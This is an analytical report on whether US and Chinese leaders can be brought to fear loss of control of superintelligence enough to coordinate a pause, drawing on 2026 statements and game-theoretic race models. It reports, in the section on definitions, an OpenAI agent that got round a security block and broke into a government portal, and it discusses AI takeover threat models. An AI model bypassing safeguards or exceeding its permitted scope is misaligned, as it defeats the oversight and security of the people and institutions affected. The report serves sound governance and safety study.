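# Can governments be persuaded to take loss of control of superintelligence seriously enough to coordinate?

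## What would it mean for a government to take loss of control seriously?

Superintelligence usually means an AI system that greatly outperforms humans at virtually all cognitive tasks, from mathematics and engineering to strategy and persuasion. Nobody has built one, though several companies are trying. Some scientists, company heads and politicians fear that the people who build the first one will be unable to control it. They call this outcome loss of control, which means that humans can no longer reliably direct, correct or stop an AI system. In the worst versions, the system kills everyone or leaves humanity with no say in its own future.

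One country cannot remove this danger by holding back alone, because another may go ahead. That is why people are interested in coordination, in which two or more governments limit or supervise AI development on terms that each expects the others to keep. The governments of the United States and China matter most here because their countries lead the field. People who worry about AI have argued since at least 2013 about whether political elites would respond well if left to themselves, and they still disagree.

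The remedies proposed for loss of control assume that governments can be persuaded to take it seriously. The most ambitious is a joint moratorium, which would halt the development of superintelligence until stated conditions are met. Engineers may work out how to count chips and inspect data centres, and lawyers may draft the treaty, but none of that helps if the leaders on both sides do not want a halt. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, argued in September 2026 that tighter regulation of the most advanced AI would need cooperation between Washington and Beijing. Initially, according to ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), President Donald Trump dismissed fears for humanity's survival as a "sick conspiracy" to give China an advantage, while Chinese leaders and state-backed media called Amodei's warnings fearmongering meant to give America an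 advantage.

The question also matters to people who think the danger is remote or exaggerated. If they are right, a leader who stays unconvinced has judged well, and a halt would sacrifice medical and economic gains to prevent something that was very unlikely to happen.

### Loss of control, misuse and a rival's dominance

Specialists define loss of control in roughly compatible ways. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* describes a system departing so far from its authorised limits that the human operator can no longer prevent, contain or reverse the result. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman et al., 2025), a report from the research organisation RAND, applies the term to situations where human oversight fails to constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI, with consequences that may be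 catastrophic. The report adds that governments have no common framework for analysing such events and no clear threshold for triggering an emergency response.

Politicians' definitions can be much looser. In a bipartisan bill in the US Congress, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025, the definition of a "loss-of-control scenario" includes a system deviating from established rules or operating beyond its intended scope. In June 2026 an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks on its own) belonging to the company OpenAI met a security block while collecting Australian health data, found a way round it and broke into a government portal. CCTV News' *世界周刊丨中美AI “拐点”？* (2026), a Chinese state television report, adds that OpenAI noticed only in August. The agent had certainly gone beyond its intended scope, but the report does not suggest that OpenAI had lost the power to shut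 it down, as the stricter definitions require.

Loss of control can be understood as a matter of degree. The Institute for Security and Technology grades the danger from Level 0, normal operation, to Level 5, where control mechanisms are fundamentally compromised and corrective measures no longer work. Isolated incidents in deployed systems are Level 2. A minister who promises to prevent "loss of control" could mean Level 2 or Level 5, and these would require very different policies.

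When leaders call AI dangerous, they more often mean something other than loss of control. They may mean misuse, in which a person uses an AI system to commit fraud, write malware or design a pathogen, and the system does what that person wants. Or they may mean that a hostile state could get the most powerful AI first and use it to dictate terms. In both cases someone controls the AI, and the worry is that it is the wrong person or state.

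The public statements of 2026 focus heavily on these two. Xi Jinping proposed during his state visit to Washington in September that the two countries "together guard against the misuse or malicious use of AI", as ChinaTechNews reported. A Chinese commentary on the visit, China Economic Net's *共促全球人工智能健康有序发展* (2026), lists disinformation, leaks of personal data, entrenched algorithmic bias and malicious misuse as the risks that keep spreading. The American order on AI security of June 2026 deals with hacking and theft. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) says the order treats AI as both a strategic asset and an emerging "attack vector". The order's text, in the Federal Register (2026), refers to protecting American technology from adversaries and to "global AI dominance".

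Lianhe Zaobao's *中美同意建立AI对话机制*, from Singapore, quotes a social media account of China's state broadcaster that names loss of control alongside misuse and malicious use. AFP's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026) reports that Xi said at the White House that the two countries should ensure AI development is "always under human control". It is hard to know how much weight to give that phrase. In November 2024 Xi and the then American president affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, so "human control" already had a narrower diplomatic meaning before anyone applied it to AI as a whole.

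Ordinary malfunction is also different from loss of control. CCTV News retells a CNN story in which a chatbot used by an American intelligence analyst misidentified a merchant ship's cargo as nuclear material. US forces were preparing to board the ship when an officer checked the report. The episode was alarming, but people were in command throughout.

Leaders' attention may drift towards misuse partly because they can picture it. When OpenAI's o-series models were current, in 2024 and 2025, the Institute for Security and Technology said that non-technical audiences struggled to put the risk of loss of control in context because, unlike malicious use, it had left no hard evidence. The incidents of 2026 have given those audiences more to look at.

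The three dangers call for different remedies. A government worried about misuse can police users and restrict access while its companies build as fast as they like. A government that fears a rival's dominance has a reason to build faster. Only loss of control threatens the builder as much as anyone else, so only that danger gives a government a selfish reason to want its own developers restrained along with the other side's. Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist and Nobel laureate, argued to CCTV News that countries could cooperate against this danger, because the United States and the Soviet Union cooperated to prevent a nuclear war neither wanted, and today no country wants AI to take over. His argument holds only if leaders think a takeover could happen.

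### Five stages from hearing to binding

"Taking it seriously" can mean anything from reading a briefing to signing a treaty, so this section divides that range into five stages. "A leader" here means the handful of people who decide a government's policy, who may well disagree among themselves.

| Stage | What would count as evidence | What people may mistake for it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The leader has heard of the danger | Describes it recognisably, even to reject it | Talk of AI "risks" in general |
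| 2. The leader believes it | Says the same in private and to hostile audiences; asks officials what would prevent it; keeps to the view when it becomes awkward | A well-turned passage in a speech |
| 3. The leader ranks it above competing aims | Gives up growth, a military programme or a lead over a rival when the aims collide | A place on a long list of priorities |
| 4. The leader acts on it at home | Imposes binding limits on developers, with penalties, aimed at systems that could escape control | Rules against hacking or theft; voluntary pledges |
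| 5. The leader binds the country together with rivals | Accepts mutual limits that the other side can check and that are costly to break | Hotlines, dialogues, joint statements |

In 2025, many policymakers had not reached even the first stage. That April, an expert working group convened by the Institute for Security and Technology noted that AI researchers were debating the specifics of loss of control while policymakers lacked a general awareness of what it was. The institute then ran two tabletop exercises simulating crises with elements of a loss-of-control incident, and became convinced that this gap was real.

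Trump has plainly passed that point. At the United Nations on 22 September 2026, he mocked warnings that AI systems could "kill us all", according to MeriTalk's *White House Brings Trump’s ‘Superintelligence’ Push to UN Security Council*. The speech is good evidence for stage one, because he must have encountered the argument to ridicule it. On its face, it is also evidence against stage two.

A speech reveals little about whether a leader believes in the danger, because a leader who doesn't can give the same speech almost as easily. A statement is better evidence when an unbeliever would have avoided making it, for instance because it angers donors, lowers share prices or gives an opponent grounds for attack. A leader who is privately frightened may also scoff in public to prevent a panic, or to avoid looking eager before a negotiation. The statements of September 2026 show how fast public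 positions can change. Within weeks of the talk of "sick conspiracy" and "fearmongering", the two governments were announcing talks on AI risk. Some minds may have changed in that time, but the simpler explanation is that neither the hostile statements nor the friendly ones reflected anyone's beliefs very closely.

A government's priorities become clear when its aims conflict. Before the Washington summit, Trump wrote that AI would be a big topic but that he wanted "to leave it exactly where it is", and at the United Nations he promised not to "stifle growth". These statements put growth and the lead over China first. A decision to give something up would be better evidence of priorities than a statement. For example, a government might delay a military system or cancel a data centre, citing loss of control when it had no more convenient reason available.

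Judging an action at the fourth stage requires looking at its target as well as its strictness. The June order on AI security was a serious act with real deadlines, including 30 days for a federal committee to prioritise the cyber defence of national security systems, but it was directed at dangers other than loss of control. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which the leaders of six technology companies signed with Trump in September, is closer to the subject because it covers internal controls and audits for the most advanced models. However, the law firm Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) notes that its commitments are voluntary. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have proposed a bill that would be binding and does address loss of control. It would ban the development of superintelligence, with penalties on a par with those for illegally developing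 nuclear weapons, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* (2026). It is still a proposal by two legislators, so it does not show that the government takes loss of control seriously.

The test for the fifth stage is whether a country has given up some freedom of action in exchange for a rival doing the same. The channel for AI incidents that Washington and Beijing announced in September does not meet it. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, pointed out that it was not yet clear which incidents would warrant using the channel or what each side would have to tell the other.

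Governments will not go through these stages in order. A president could sign a strict law because voters want one. A Quinnipiac University poll found that 71 per cent of respondents preferred stricter guardrails on AI. Two governments could also agree to limits because both are short of money. So an act at stage four or five does not prove belief at stage two. Someone who only wants a halt might not care, but a policy adopted because of polls is likely to last only about as long as public support for it. Belief does not guarantee restraint either, since a leader who is convinced that superintelligence is coming may decide to build it first.

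### "Super intelligence" as an official word

In September 2026 the American government made the evidence harder to interpret by changing its vocabulary. Trump told the United Nations that "artificial" made the technology "sound fake" and that he preferred "super intelligence", or "SI". A week later, on 29 September, he signed an executive order requiring federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with the new term in official letters, websites, reports and policy documents.

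The order, which the Hindustan Times printed in *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, defines SI as whatever existing law already calls artificial intelligence. That law covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives set by humans, which is broad enough to include software that suggests films. The order's opening section justifies the change by citing the technology's "promise, potential, and rapidly advancing capabilities" and its "limitless opportunities". It mentions no danger. One can fairly infer from the order a belief that AI is becoming very powerful, but the text does not mention the possibility that people might lose control of it.

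The clearest illustration is the agreement with China. The American fact sheet on the Washington summit announces a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and a channel for "SI incidents". The official Chinese text, in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), has the same commitments under the names "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" and "AI incidents". The American wording therefore doesn't show that the two governments agreed to discuss superintelligence in the scientific sense, meaning machines that surpass humanity. Such an agreement would be remarkable evidence for the second stage and perhaps the third.

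The White House also claimed that the two leaders had agreed on the new name, and Trump wrote that Xi seemed to like it. China's foreign ministry replied that it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, but it kept writing "AI". VietNamNet's *Mỹ và Trung Quốc thiết lập đường dây nóng*, relaying the Russian state broadcaster RT, reports Trump as saying that the leaders spent little time on AI and that most of that time went on his decision to rename it. This account is second-hand and comes from a source with its own interests, so it deserves caution.

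Other American statements of the period can mislead in the same way, because they also use "superintelligence" to mean AI. When Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Security Council that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme of control for superintelligence", he was refusing international control of AI in general. His phrase "harmful uses of superintelligence" refers to misuse of AI. The "Super Intelligence Force" that Trump announced on 4 October (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*) takes its name from the same relabelling. A reader can check what such a statement claims by replacing "SI" with "AI".

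The two meanings could still converge. The order gave the president's science adviser 60 days, until late November 2026, to propose a legal definition of "super intelligence" that reflects the capabilities the order describes. Arnold & Porter point out that only Congress can change the statute. A narrower definition could change which systems fall under the laws that now refer to artificial intelligence. Agencies such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology have already begun rewording their communications, and on 8 October Trump posted that the White House regards anyone who still says "artificial intelligence" as "THE ENEMY".

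## How much must leaders fear loss of control before restraint serves their own interest?

Leaders who believe that a superintelligence could escape control may still want to build one, because they fear that a rival will get there first. Critics of a moratorium often describe this as a prisoner's dilemma, in which both sides would be better off if both held back, but each does better by going ahead whatever the other does. Going ahead wins the race if the rival pauses and avoids conceding it if the rival doesn't. Neither side has much reason to trust the other's promise to pause, because the other would gain by breaking it.

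In a trust dilemma, as in a prisoner's dilemma, each side prefers mutual restraint to a mutual race, but it races only if it expects the other to race. Katzke and Futerman (2025) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that the contest for superintelligence is a trust dilemma. If so, each side only needs good reason to think that the other will hold back, whereas in a prisoner's dilemma a treaty has to punish cheating heavily enough to change what each side wants.

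Whether Washington and Beijing face a prisoner's dilemma or a trust game depends partly on how bad their leaders think loss of control would be. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) tried to calculate the threshold between the two games.

### A race between two states

Their paper is a preprint from May 2026 and has not been peer reviewed. Two of its seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which called in October 2025 for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, so the conclusion suits a campaign that some of them support. But an appendix sets out the mathematics, so anyone can check it.

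In the model, two states each decide once whether to race or to pause. One of them then reaches superintelligence first. If that state keeps control of it, the authors count this as a payoff of 1 and measure everything else against it. Four quantities determine what each state should do:

- The capability gap is the frontrunner's lead over the laggard in things like computing power, research progress and GDP. A gap of 0 means parity.
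- The winner's advantage, W, is how much better off the state that gets superintelligence first is than the state that comes second. The loser of a safe race gets 1 − W, which is nothing if W = 1 and 0.3 if W = 0.7.
- The cost of uncontrolled superintelligence, C, is how bad a catastrophe would be compared with how good a safe win would be. Both states pay it, whichever of them built the system.
- Uncertainty, written as the Greek letter sigma, is the scope for luck. The authors describe it as doubt about whether superintelligence is possible, but somebody always wins in their formulas, so in practice sigma sets how often the weaker state beats the stronger one.

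In the model, a state that wins has a 15 per cent chance of losing control if it raced and none if it paused. The 15 per cent figure draws on surveys of AI researchers, in which between 38 and 51 per cent of respondents saw at least a 10 per cent chance of such an outcome. Racing also brings speed, which raises a state's chance of winning against a pausing rival from 50 to 82 per cent when the two are at parity and sigma is 0.1.

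To see what C means, suppose W = 1 and a leader must choose between certain defeat by the rival and a gamble that ends in either safe victory or catastrophe. A leader with C = 1.6 would gamble if the chance of catastrophe was below about 38 per cent, while one with C = 8.9 would do so only if it was below about 10 per cent.

The model has four possible outcomes. In Safe Harmony, both states pause because racing is too dangerous to be worth the prize. In Preemption, which includes the prisoner's dilemma, both race because each fears its rival's victory most, even if they think the race will probably end in ruin. Trust corresponds to the trust game. In Subversion, the frontrunner is frightened enough to pause and likely to win anyway, but the laggard races because it sees a small chance of overtaking it.

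### Where the thresholds fall

Each state has two thresholds. Above its cooperation threshold, a state will pause if its rival pauses. Above its unilateral threshold, it will pause even if its rival races. Written with r for the chance of catastrophe when racing, the formulas in the appendix are:

cooperation threshold: C = (W ÷ r) × (1 − e^(−B)) × Q − 1

unilateral threshold: C = ((1 − r) × W ÷ r) × (e^B − 1) × Q − 1

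Q is the rival's chance of winning when both states make the same choice, and it equals 0.5 at parity. B is the speed gained by racing, set equal to r divided by sigma. The number e is about 2.718.

For two evenly matched states with W = 1 and sigma = 0.1, B is 0.15 ÷ 0.1, or 1.5. The cooperation threshold is 6.67 × 0.777 × 0.5 − 1, or about 1.6, and the unilateral threshold is 5.67 × 3.48 × 0.5 − 1, or about 8.9. Both states race if C is below 1.6, face a trust game if C is between 1.6 and 8.9, and pause if C is above 8.9, whatever the other does.

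The payoffs to one state show why its choice changes as C rises:

| C | Both pause | It races, rival pauses | Both race | It pauses, rival races |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.28 | 0.06 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.33 | −0.03 | −0.19 |
| 10 | 0.50 | −0.53 | −1.08 | −1.04 |

With C at 1, each state does better by racing whatever its rival does, although both would prefer a mutual pause to a mutual race. With C at 3, a state no longer gains by racing against a pausing rival, but pausing alone is still its worst outcome. With C at 10, even pausing alone is slightly better than joining the race.

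Roussel and colleagues show their thresholds only as curves on charts. The figures in both tables are computed from their formulas, with r set to 0.15.

| Situation | Which state | Cooperation threshold | Unilateral threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parity, W = 1, sigma = 0.1 | Either | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Parity, W = 0.7, sigma = 0.1 | Either | 0.8 | 5.9 |
| Parity, W = 1, sigma = 0.2 | Either | 0.8 | 2.2 |
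| Gap of 0.1, W = 1, sigma = 0.1 | Frontrunner | 0.4 | 4.3 |
| Gap of 0.1, W = 1, sigma = 0.1 | Laggard | 2.8 | 13.4 |

Reducing the winner's advantage from 1 to 0.7 halves the fear needed for a joint pause, because a state that loses the race still gets something. A credible promise to share the benefits of superintelligence could therefore partly substitute for fear. More uncertainty also helps, because cutting corners improves a state's odds less when luck matters more. With sigma at 0.2, racing against a pausing rival raises the chance of winning only to 68 per cent.

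When there is a capability gap, the laggard needs a much higher C than the frontrunner before it would join a pause. With a gap of 0.1, the frontrunner would join once C passed 0.4, since it would probably win after a pause too, while the laggard would need a C of 2.8. If both put C at 2, the laggard races and the frontrunner then races as well, so frightening the government in front would not be enough.

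At a gap of 0.1, Subversion does not occur, because the frontrunner pauses alone only when C is above 4.3, and at that level the laggard is willing to pause too. At a gap of 0.2, Subversion occurs when C is between about 1.4 and 3.6. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, another model of risky technology races, gives a more reassuring result for weak laggards. When the rivals are only moderately hostile or the laggard is not very capable, the laggard does not use the risky technology unless it catches up.

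### How sure a leader must be of the rival

In a trust game, both a mutual pause and a mutual race are stable, so fear of catastrophe alone does not determine which one happens. A leader must also estimate how likely the rival is to pause. By a rough calculation from the payoffs above, with C at 2, pausing is the better choice only if the leader thinks the rival is at least 79 per cent likely to pause. That threshold falls to 48 per cent with C at 3 and 13 per cent with C at 6.

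Fear and trust can therefore substitute for each other to some extent. Leaders who are only just worried enough to want a joint pause need strong assurance, probably from inspections or other verification. Much more frightened leaders might accept a deal they couldn't check very well. People who object that no AI treaty could be verified well enough are assuming some level of fear, and their objection weakens if leaders are more afraid than that.

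### The missing disagreement about probability

The model's main weakness is that it fixes the chance of catastrophe at 15 per cent. Two leaders can agree that human extinction would be infinitely worse than losing a race and still disagree about whether it could happen. Anyone who accepts both the 15 per cent figure and the possibility of extinction would quite plausibly have a C well above 1.6.

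A sceptical leader might reply that the real chance is close to zero. For that leader, the size of C hardly matters.

Rearranging the cooperation formula shows how the required C depends on r, the chance of catastrophe. At parity, with W = 1 and the speed gained by racing held fixed, a state joins a pause when r × (1 + C) exceeds about 0.39. When r is 15 per cent, C must exceed 1.6, as before. At 5 per cent it must exceed 6.8, at 1 per cent it must exceed 38, and at zero no value is high enough. In the paper's own formulas the threshold rises much less, because r also sets the speed gained by racing. Lowering r to 1 per cent makes racing barely faster than pausing, so C need only exceed about 3.8.

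*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a post by a philosophy teacher on the forum LessWrong, varies the probability of doom. In its simpler game, a state that builds alone is certain to get superintelligence first, and nothing changes if nobody builds. The game becomes a trust game at a 10 per cent chance of doom if doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, and at 1 per cent if it is 99 times as bad. The post replies to the commentator Hunter Ash, who had argued that deterrence fails unless the chance of doom is "well north of 50%". By the post's arithmetic, the threshold is that high only for someone who thinks doom is no worse than winning is good.

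Some people may think roughly that. A commenter on the post pointed out that building superintelligence quickly could determine whether an individual decision-maker dies of old age or lives almost indefinitely. An elderly ruler who believed this would place a very high value on a safe win, which is the outcome C is measured against.

### What a pause means in the model

In the model, when both states pause, they delay superintelligence to allow for safety work, and one of them still gets it first, safely. Many supporters of a moratorium want a halt that might last for decades, which a leader could value quite differently from the pause in the model.

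Which country needs more persuading depends on what follows the pause. In the example with a gap of 0.1, the laggard resists a pause because it would probably lose the safe race that follows. Suppose instead that a mutual pause means nobody builds superintelligence, and that both states value this halfway between winning and losing. The same arithmetic then gives a cooperation threshold of about 2.1 for the frontrunner and 0.3 for the laggard. The frontrunner is now more reluctant, because a long halt stops a race it expected to win. So the paper's finding that the laggard needs more fear applies to a short pause and may be backwards for a long one.

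### One shared belief, one decision, one mind per state

Roussel and colleagues give both states the same C and leave differing beliefs for later work, but their formulas suggest what would happen if beliefs differed. Suppose two evenly matched states have W = 1 and sigma = 0.1, and one government puts C at 3 while the other puts it at 1. The second government races regardless. The first would have joined a pause, but it races too because the second won't pause. The outcome is the same as if neither were worried. A government that put C above 8.9 would stop alone, and its less frightened rival would probably win. Persuading one government therefore achieves little unless the other is persuaded too.

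The model also treats each state as a single actor making one decision. In practice, a president faces elections and lobbying, and may not be in office when the benefits of restraint arrive. The authors acknowledge that the American electoral cycle gives weight to short-term choices that may go against the country's long-term interest. Leaders can also revise their decisions as they learn more. The authors expect that in a longer game, a state would pause only until further safety work was worth less to it than getting ahead of its rival.

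### RAND's model and the problem of stopping alone

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) built a simpler model for RAND in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*. They define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can substitute for human cognition on most or all economic and military tasks, a lower bar than superintelligence. In the model, two countries each choose between a baseline pace and an accelerated one. The first to reach AGI gets A and the second gets B. If either accelerates, both suffer a shared harm, c. If only one accelerates, the other has a chance x, below one half, of reaching AGI first.

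The countries are in a prisoner's dilemma if (0.5 − x) × (A − B) is greater than c. This product is what a country expects to gain by accelerating while its rival does not. If c is greater, they are in a trust game, which the RAND researchers call a coordination game.

The two models agree almost exactly on this point. If A − B is 1 and x is 0.18, the pausing state's chance in the parity example above, c has to exceed 0.32. In Roussel and colleagues' model, a C of 1.6 produces the same expected loss. This agreement is weaker confirmation than it may look, because both groups made similar assumptions.

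The two models differ on the effect of extreme fear. In RAND's model, no value of c is large enough to make a country hold back alone. Once its rival accelerates, both countries suffer c whether or not the first holds back, so holding back only reduces its chance of coming first. In the Roussel model, a state that pauses alone might still win, and if it does, no catastrophe follows. Its restraint reduces the danger a little, which is why enough fear can produce Safe Harmony. The difference comes from whether a country can make the world safer by stopping alone, which depends on whether the cautious side has a real chance of finishing first.

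Abraham and colleagues also studied a version with many rounds, in which AGI may or may not arrive in each one. Cooperation is easier to sustain in this version if AGI is likely to be far off and if steady development brings better returns in the meantime than acceleration does. Countries can also punish a cheater by accelerating permanently, if they can detect the cheating. Ordinary commercial AI could help sustain cooperation, since a government earning well from existing systems has something to lose by starting a race. This incentive weakens as AGI seems closer, because fewer rounds remain in which to earn those returns.

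In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a preprint, the size of the catastrophe does not affect whether rivals race. The payoffs in *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026) show why. The side that deploys first gets a larger share of the benefits than the side that follows, but both face the same expected loss from a catastrophe, so the difference between their payoffs does not depend on the catastrophe's size. A larger catastrophe only widens the 2025 preprint's "suicide region", in which rivals deploy even though they expect to lose by it.

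The result is correct for a government choosing between going first and going second. It does not cover a choice between racing and a joint halt, because a halt would avoid the expected loss and going second would not. Root (2026) found in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, another RAND publication, that adding cumulative existential risks to a model of the race could create conditions for cooperation. A leader's fear can therefore have no effect or decide the choice, depending on whether a joint halt is actually available.

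### Does it help to know how far ahead the rival is?

All these models build on work that began well before governments took an interest. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team chooses how much safety to give up for speed, and its score is its capability minus its safety. The team with the highest score wins, and its safety level is the probability of avoiding disaster. "Enmity" measures how much a team minds a rival's success. At an enmity of 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

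More enmity always increased the danger, in line with what Roussel and colleagues found for W, and more teams usually did too. More surprisingly, so did knowing more about the teams' capabilities. For two teams with an enmity of 1, in a race where capability counts for up to twice as much as corner-cutting, the paper's formulas give no risk of disaster if neither team knows anyone's capability, including its own. The risk is 33 per cent if each knows only its own and 42 per cent if each knows both. Halving the enmity cuts the last two figures to about 19 and 23 per cent. Knowledge raises the risk because a team is tempted to cut corners when it knows a rival is close, but can't be sure that doing so would help when it knows nothing.

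Emery-Xu, Park and Trager found this too simple in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (2023; published in the Journal of Conflict Resolution in 2024). Armstrong and his colleagues had assumed that the team with the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu and his co-authors added luck, using the same kind of formula that Roussel and colleagues later used, and called a race decisive when a small lead makes victory very likely. High decisiveness therefore means low sigma. Decisive races were usually more dangerous, and here the two papers agree.

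Openness, however, could reduce or increase the danger, because states compete less when they learn they are far apart and more recklessly when they learn they are close. In most conditions the calming effect was stronger, so public knowledge of capabilities was more dangerous than secrecy only in highly decisive races. The paper's example of the harm of secrecy is the missile race of the 1950s, when American officials thought the Soviet Union was far ahead and hurried to catch up. By the time they discovered their mistake in 1961, the United States had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had four.

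This complicates Roussel and colleagues' guess that uncertainty about who is ahead would make a moratorium more stable. That may be true late in a close race. Earlier on, inspections could calm both sides by revealing a large gap. They would be riskier if they revealed that the two countries were level and nearly finished.

In both Armstrong's model and the main version of Emery-Xu's, a disaster can be no worse than a bitter enemy's victory. That assumption suits many military technologies, but loss of control is unusual because it could be worse than losing to an enemy. The Roussel model's main addition is to allow for this with a larger C. Emery-Xu and colleagues go further on differing beliefs, suggesting that democracies may mind disasters more than autocracies do. They find that a democracy facing a less worried rival gives up some of its own safety in response. Their evidence for the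 difference between regimes comes from attitudes to military casualties, so it is a weak guide to how Beijing or Washington would think about superintelligence.

### Is the fear rising?

Roussel and colleagues accept that there currently seems to be limited room for a moratorium, but they argue that this room is growing because governments see loss of control as increasingly damaging. Their evidence is mostly from 2023 to 2025. They cite the open letter of March 2023, which called for a six-month pause in training the largest models and attracted over 30,000 signatures. They also cite the statement two months later that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The rest of their evidence includes polls, the Biden administration's executive order of October 2023, the Bletchley Declaration signed by 28 countries the following month, and the network of AI safety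 institutes agreed in Seoul in May 2024.

This is good evidence that researchers were worried and that officials had heard them. It is much weaker evidence about C, which in the model is how a handful of leaders would weigh a catastrophe against victory. A government can sign a declaration or fund an institute without giving up much. The evidence also predates Trump's speech at the United Nations in September 2026.

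According to the paper, this conclusion depends on the other variables staying the same, and they may not. An AI system impressive enough to frighten a president would probably also convince him that superintelligence is achievable and that a lead will decide who gets it, which lowers sigma in the model. If sigma falls from 0.2 to 0.1 at parity, the cooperation threshold doubles from about 0.8 to 1.6, so a leader's C would also have to double for him to stay on the edge of joining a pause.

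## Will leaders come to see the threat on their own?

Restraint requires leaders on both sides to fear losing control of superintelligence, and it may or may not take a campaign to make them afraid. In 2013 Luke Muehlhauser, then head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian organisation that studies the dangers of superintelligence, asked whether the world's elites would handle the creation of human-level AI "just fine" without special effort from people like him. He answered "probably not", though he thought the question deserved more study.

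Muehlhauser began with the case for hope, crediting its basic structure to the researcher Carl Shulman, who did not necessarily endorse it. In this argument, visible signs would probably precede dangerous AI, because computers had mostly improved smoothly at tasks such as vision and speech. Elites would respond to those signs, as they had to the risk of an asteroid strike, and could find good advice by following simple rules, such as listening to Nobel laureates. Self-interest would also push them to act, though it may not do so with climate change.

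He was not much reassured, because elites often fail to act despite plenty of warning. His examples included the 2008 financial crisis and the Iraq War. He thought there was a more than 10 per cent chance that AI would arrive without visible signs. He also expected that any safety measures elites did take would be inadequate.

In *Elites and AI*, Muehlhauser (2013) then collected other people's opinions, warning that the sample was not representative. The cryptographer Wei Dai expected mainstream elites to scramble to slow AI down at the last minute, probably too late. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, was more hopeful because he thought each control problem would follow a slightly easier one with slightly lower stakes, which would give people practice.

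Jonah Sinick, formerly of the charity evaluator GiveWell, was the most optimistic. He noted that countries had built more than 10,000 nuclear weapons but used only two in war, and he thought that the most powerful people tended to be the most rational. Commenters replied that people who gain power have mainly shown that they are good at gaining it, and that narrowly avoiding nuclear war does not reflect well on human judgment. Sinick answered that leaders have advisers who listen to scientists, and that the arguments about AI are no harder to follow than those about global warming. Another commenter pointed out that Congress had done little to protect critical infrastructure from geomagnetic storms, although scientists agreed about the risk.

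### The argument from self-preservation

One version of the hopeful case needs no altruism or unusual wisdom:

1. Rulers want to survive and to keep power.
2. An uncontrolled superintelligence would threaten both.
3. Signs of the danger will be visible before it is too late.
4. Therefore rulers will notice the danger and act.

Anna Salamon, a MIRI researcher whom Muehlhauser quoted, made an early version of Hinton's point that no country wants AI to take over. She said that somebody would have benefited if Germany had built the atomic bomb first, but nobody benefits if an AI escapes human control and kills everyone.

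Few people would dispute the first premise, but a ruler who wants to survive has reason to hold back only if doing so improves the chance of surviving. One of Muehlhauser's commenters thought the incentives were no better than for climate change, because whoever holds back makes the sacrifice alone while everyone shares the benefit. The economist James Miller made a related point when explaining why private investors might fund an AI that could destroy mankind. He imagined a gambler who learns that the world will end if a certain horse loses. The gambler should bet everything on that horse, since any money he kept would be worthless if it lost. The analogy fits an investor, whose stake barely changes the odds of disaster, better than it fits an American or Chinese leader, who could stop the AI from being built.

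American presidents' short terms, which discourage restraint, also weaken the first premise, though less so the sooner the danger is expected. Short terms matter less in China, which removed its constitutional limit on presidential terms in 2018.

Rulers may accept that a hostile superintelligence would threaten them and still doubt that anyone could build one. Or they may think somebody could simply unplug it, a reaction one commenter feared in 2013. If they ask experts, they will get answers that are hard to combine. *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously* (2024), by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, reports that the median AI researcher in a December 2023 survey put the chance of AI causing extinction-level harm at 5 per cent. In a survey published by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence in March 2025, 76 per cent of 475 researchers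 doubted that scaling up current methods would produce general intelligence. The two results are compatible, but leaders would quote whichever one supported their existing preference for acting or waiting.

A leader who followed Muehlhauser's rule about Nobel laureates would now be alarmed. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, put the chance of AI wiping out humanity within a decade above 10 per cent, and Hinton, who won his Nobel prize in 2024, told the BBC that this was "not unreasonable". Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* (2026) objects to the rule itself, arguing that journalists and politicians defer to people in the industry, who have cultivated a myth of their own genius, and listen much less to critics. But Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak more freely, so the charge of self-interest fits him poorly.

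Company heads have a clearer conflict of interest, since they sell what they warn about. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* (2026) describes a theory that company heads want to slow down because the race is costing them too much. Bengio instead sees the conflict of interest among rich individuals and lobbies who stand to gain from speed. A leader can therefore find a reason to discount almost any adviser whose conclusion is unwelcome.

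### Visible signs and what people make of them

The third premise once looked like the weakest. Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's founder, argued in 2017 that there would be "no fire alarm" for artificial general intelligence, meaning no event that would let everyone know that everyone else also thought it was time to act. He had earlier pictured a small team in a basement building an AI that could rewrite itself. Outsiders would have seen little of such a project.

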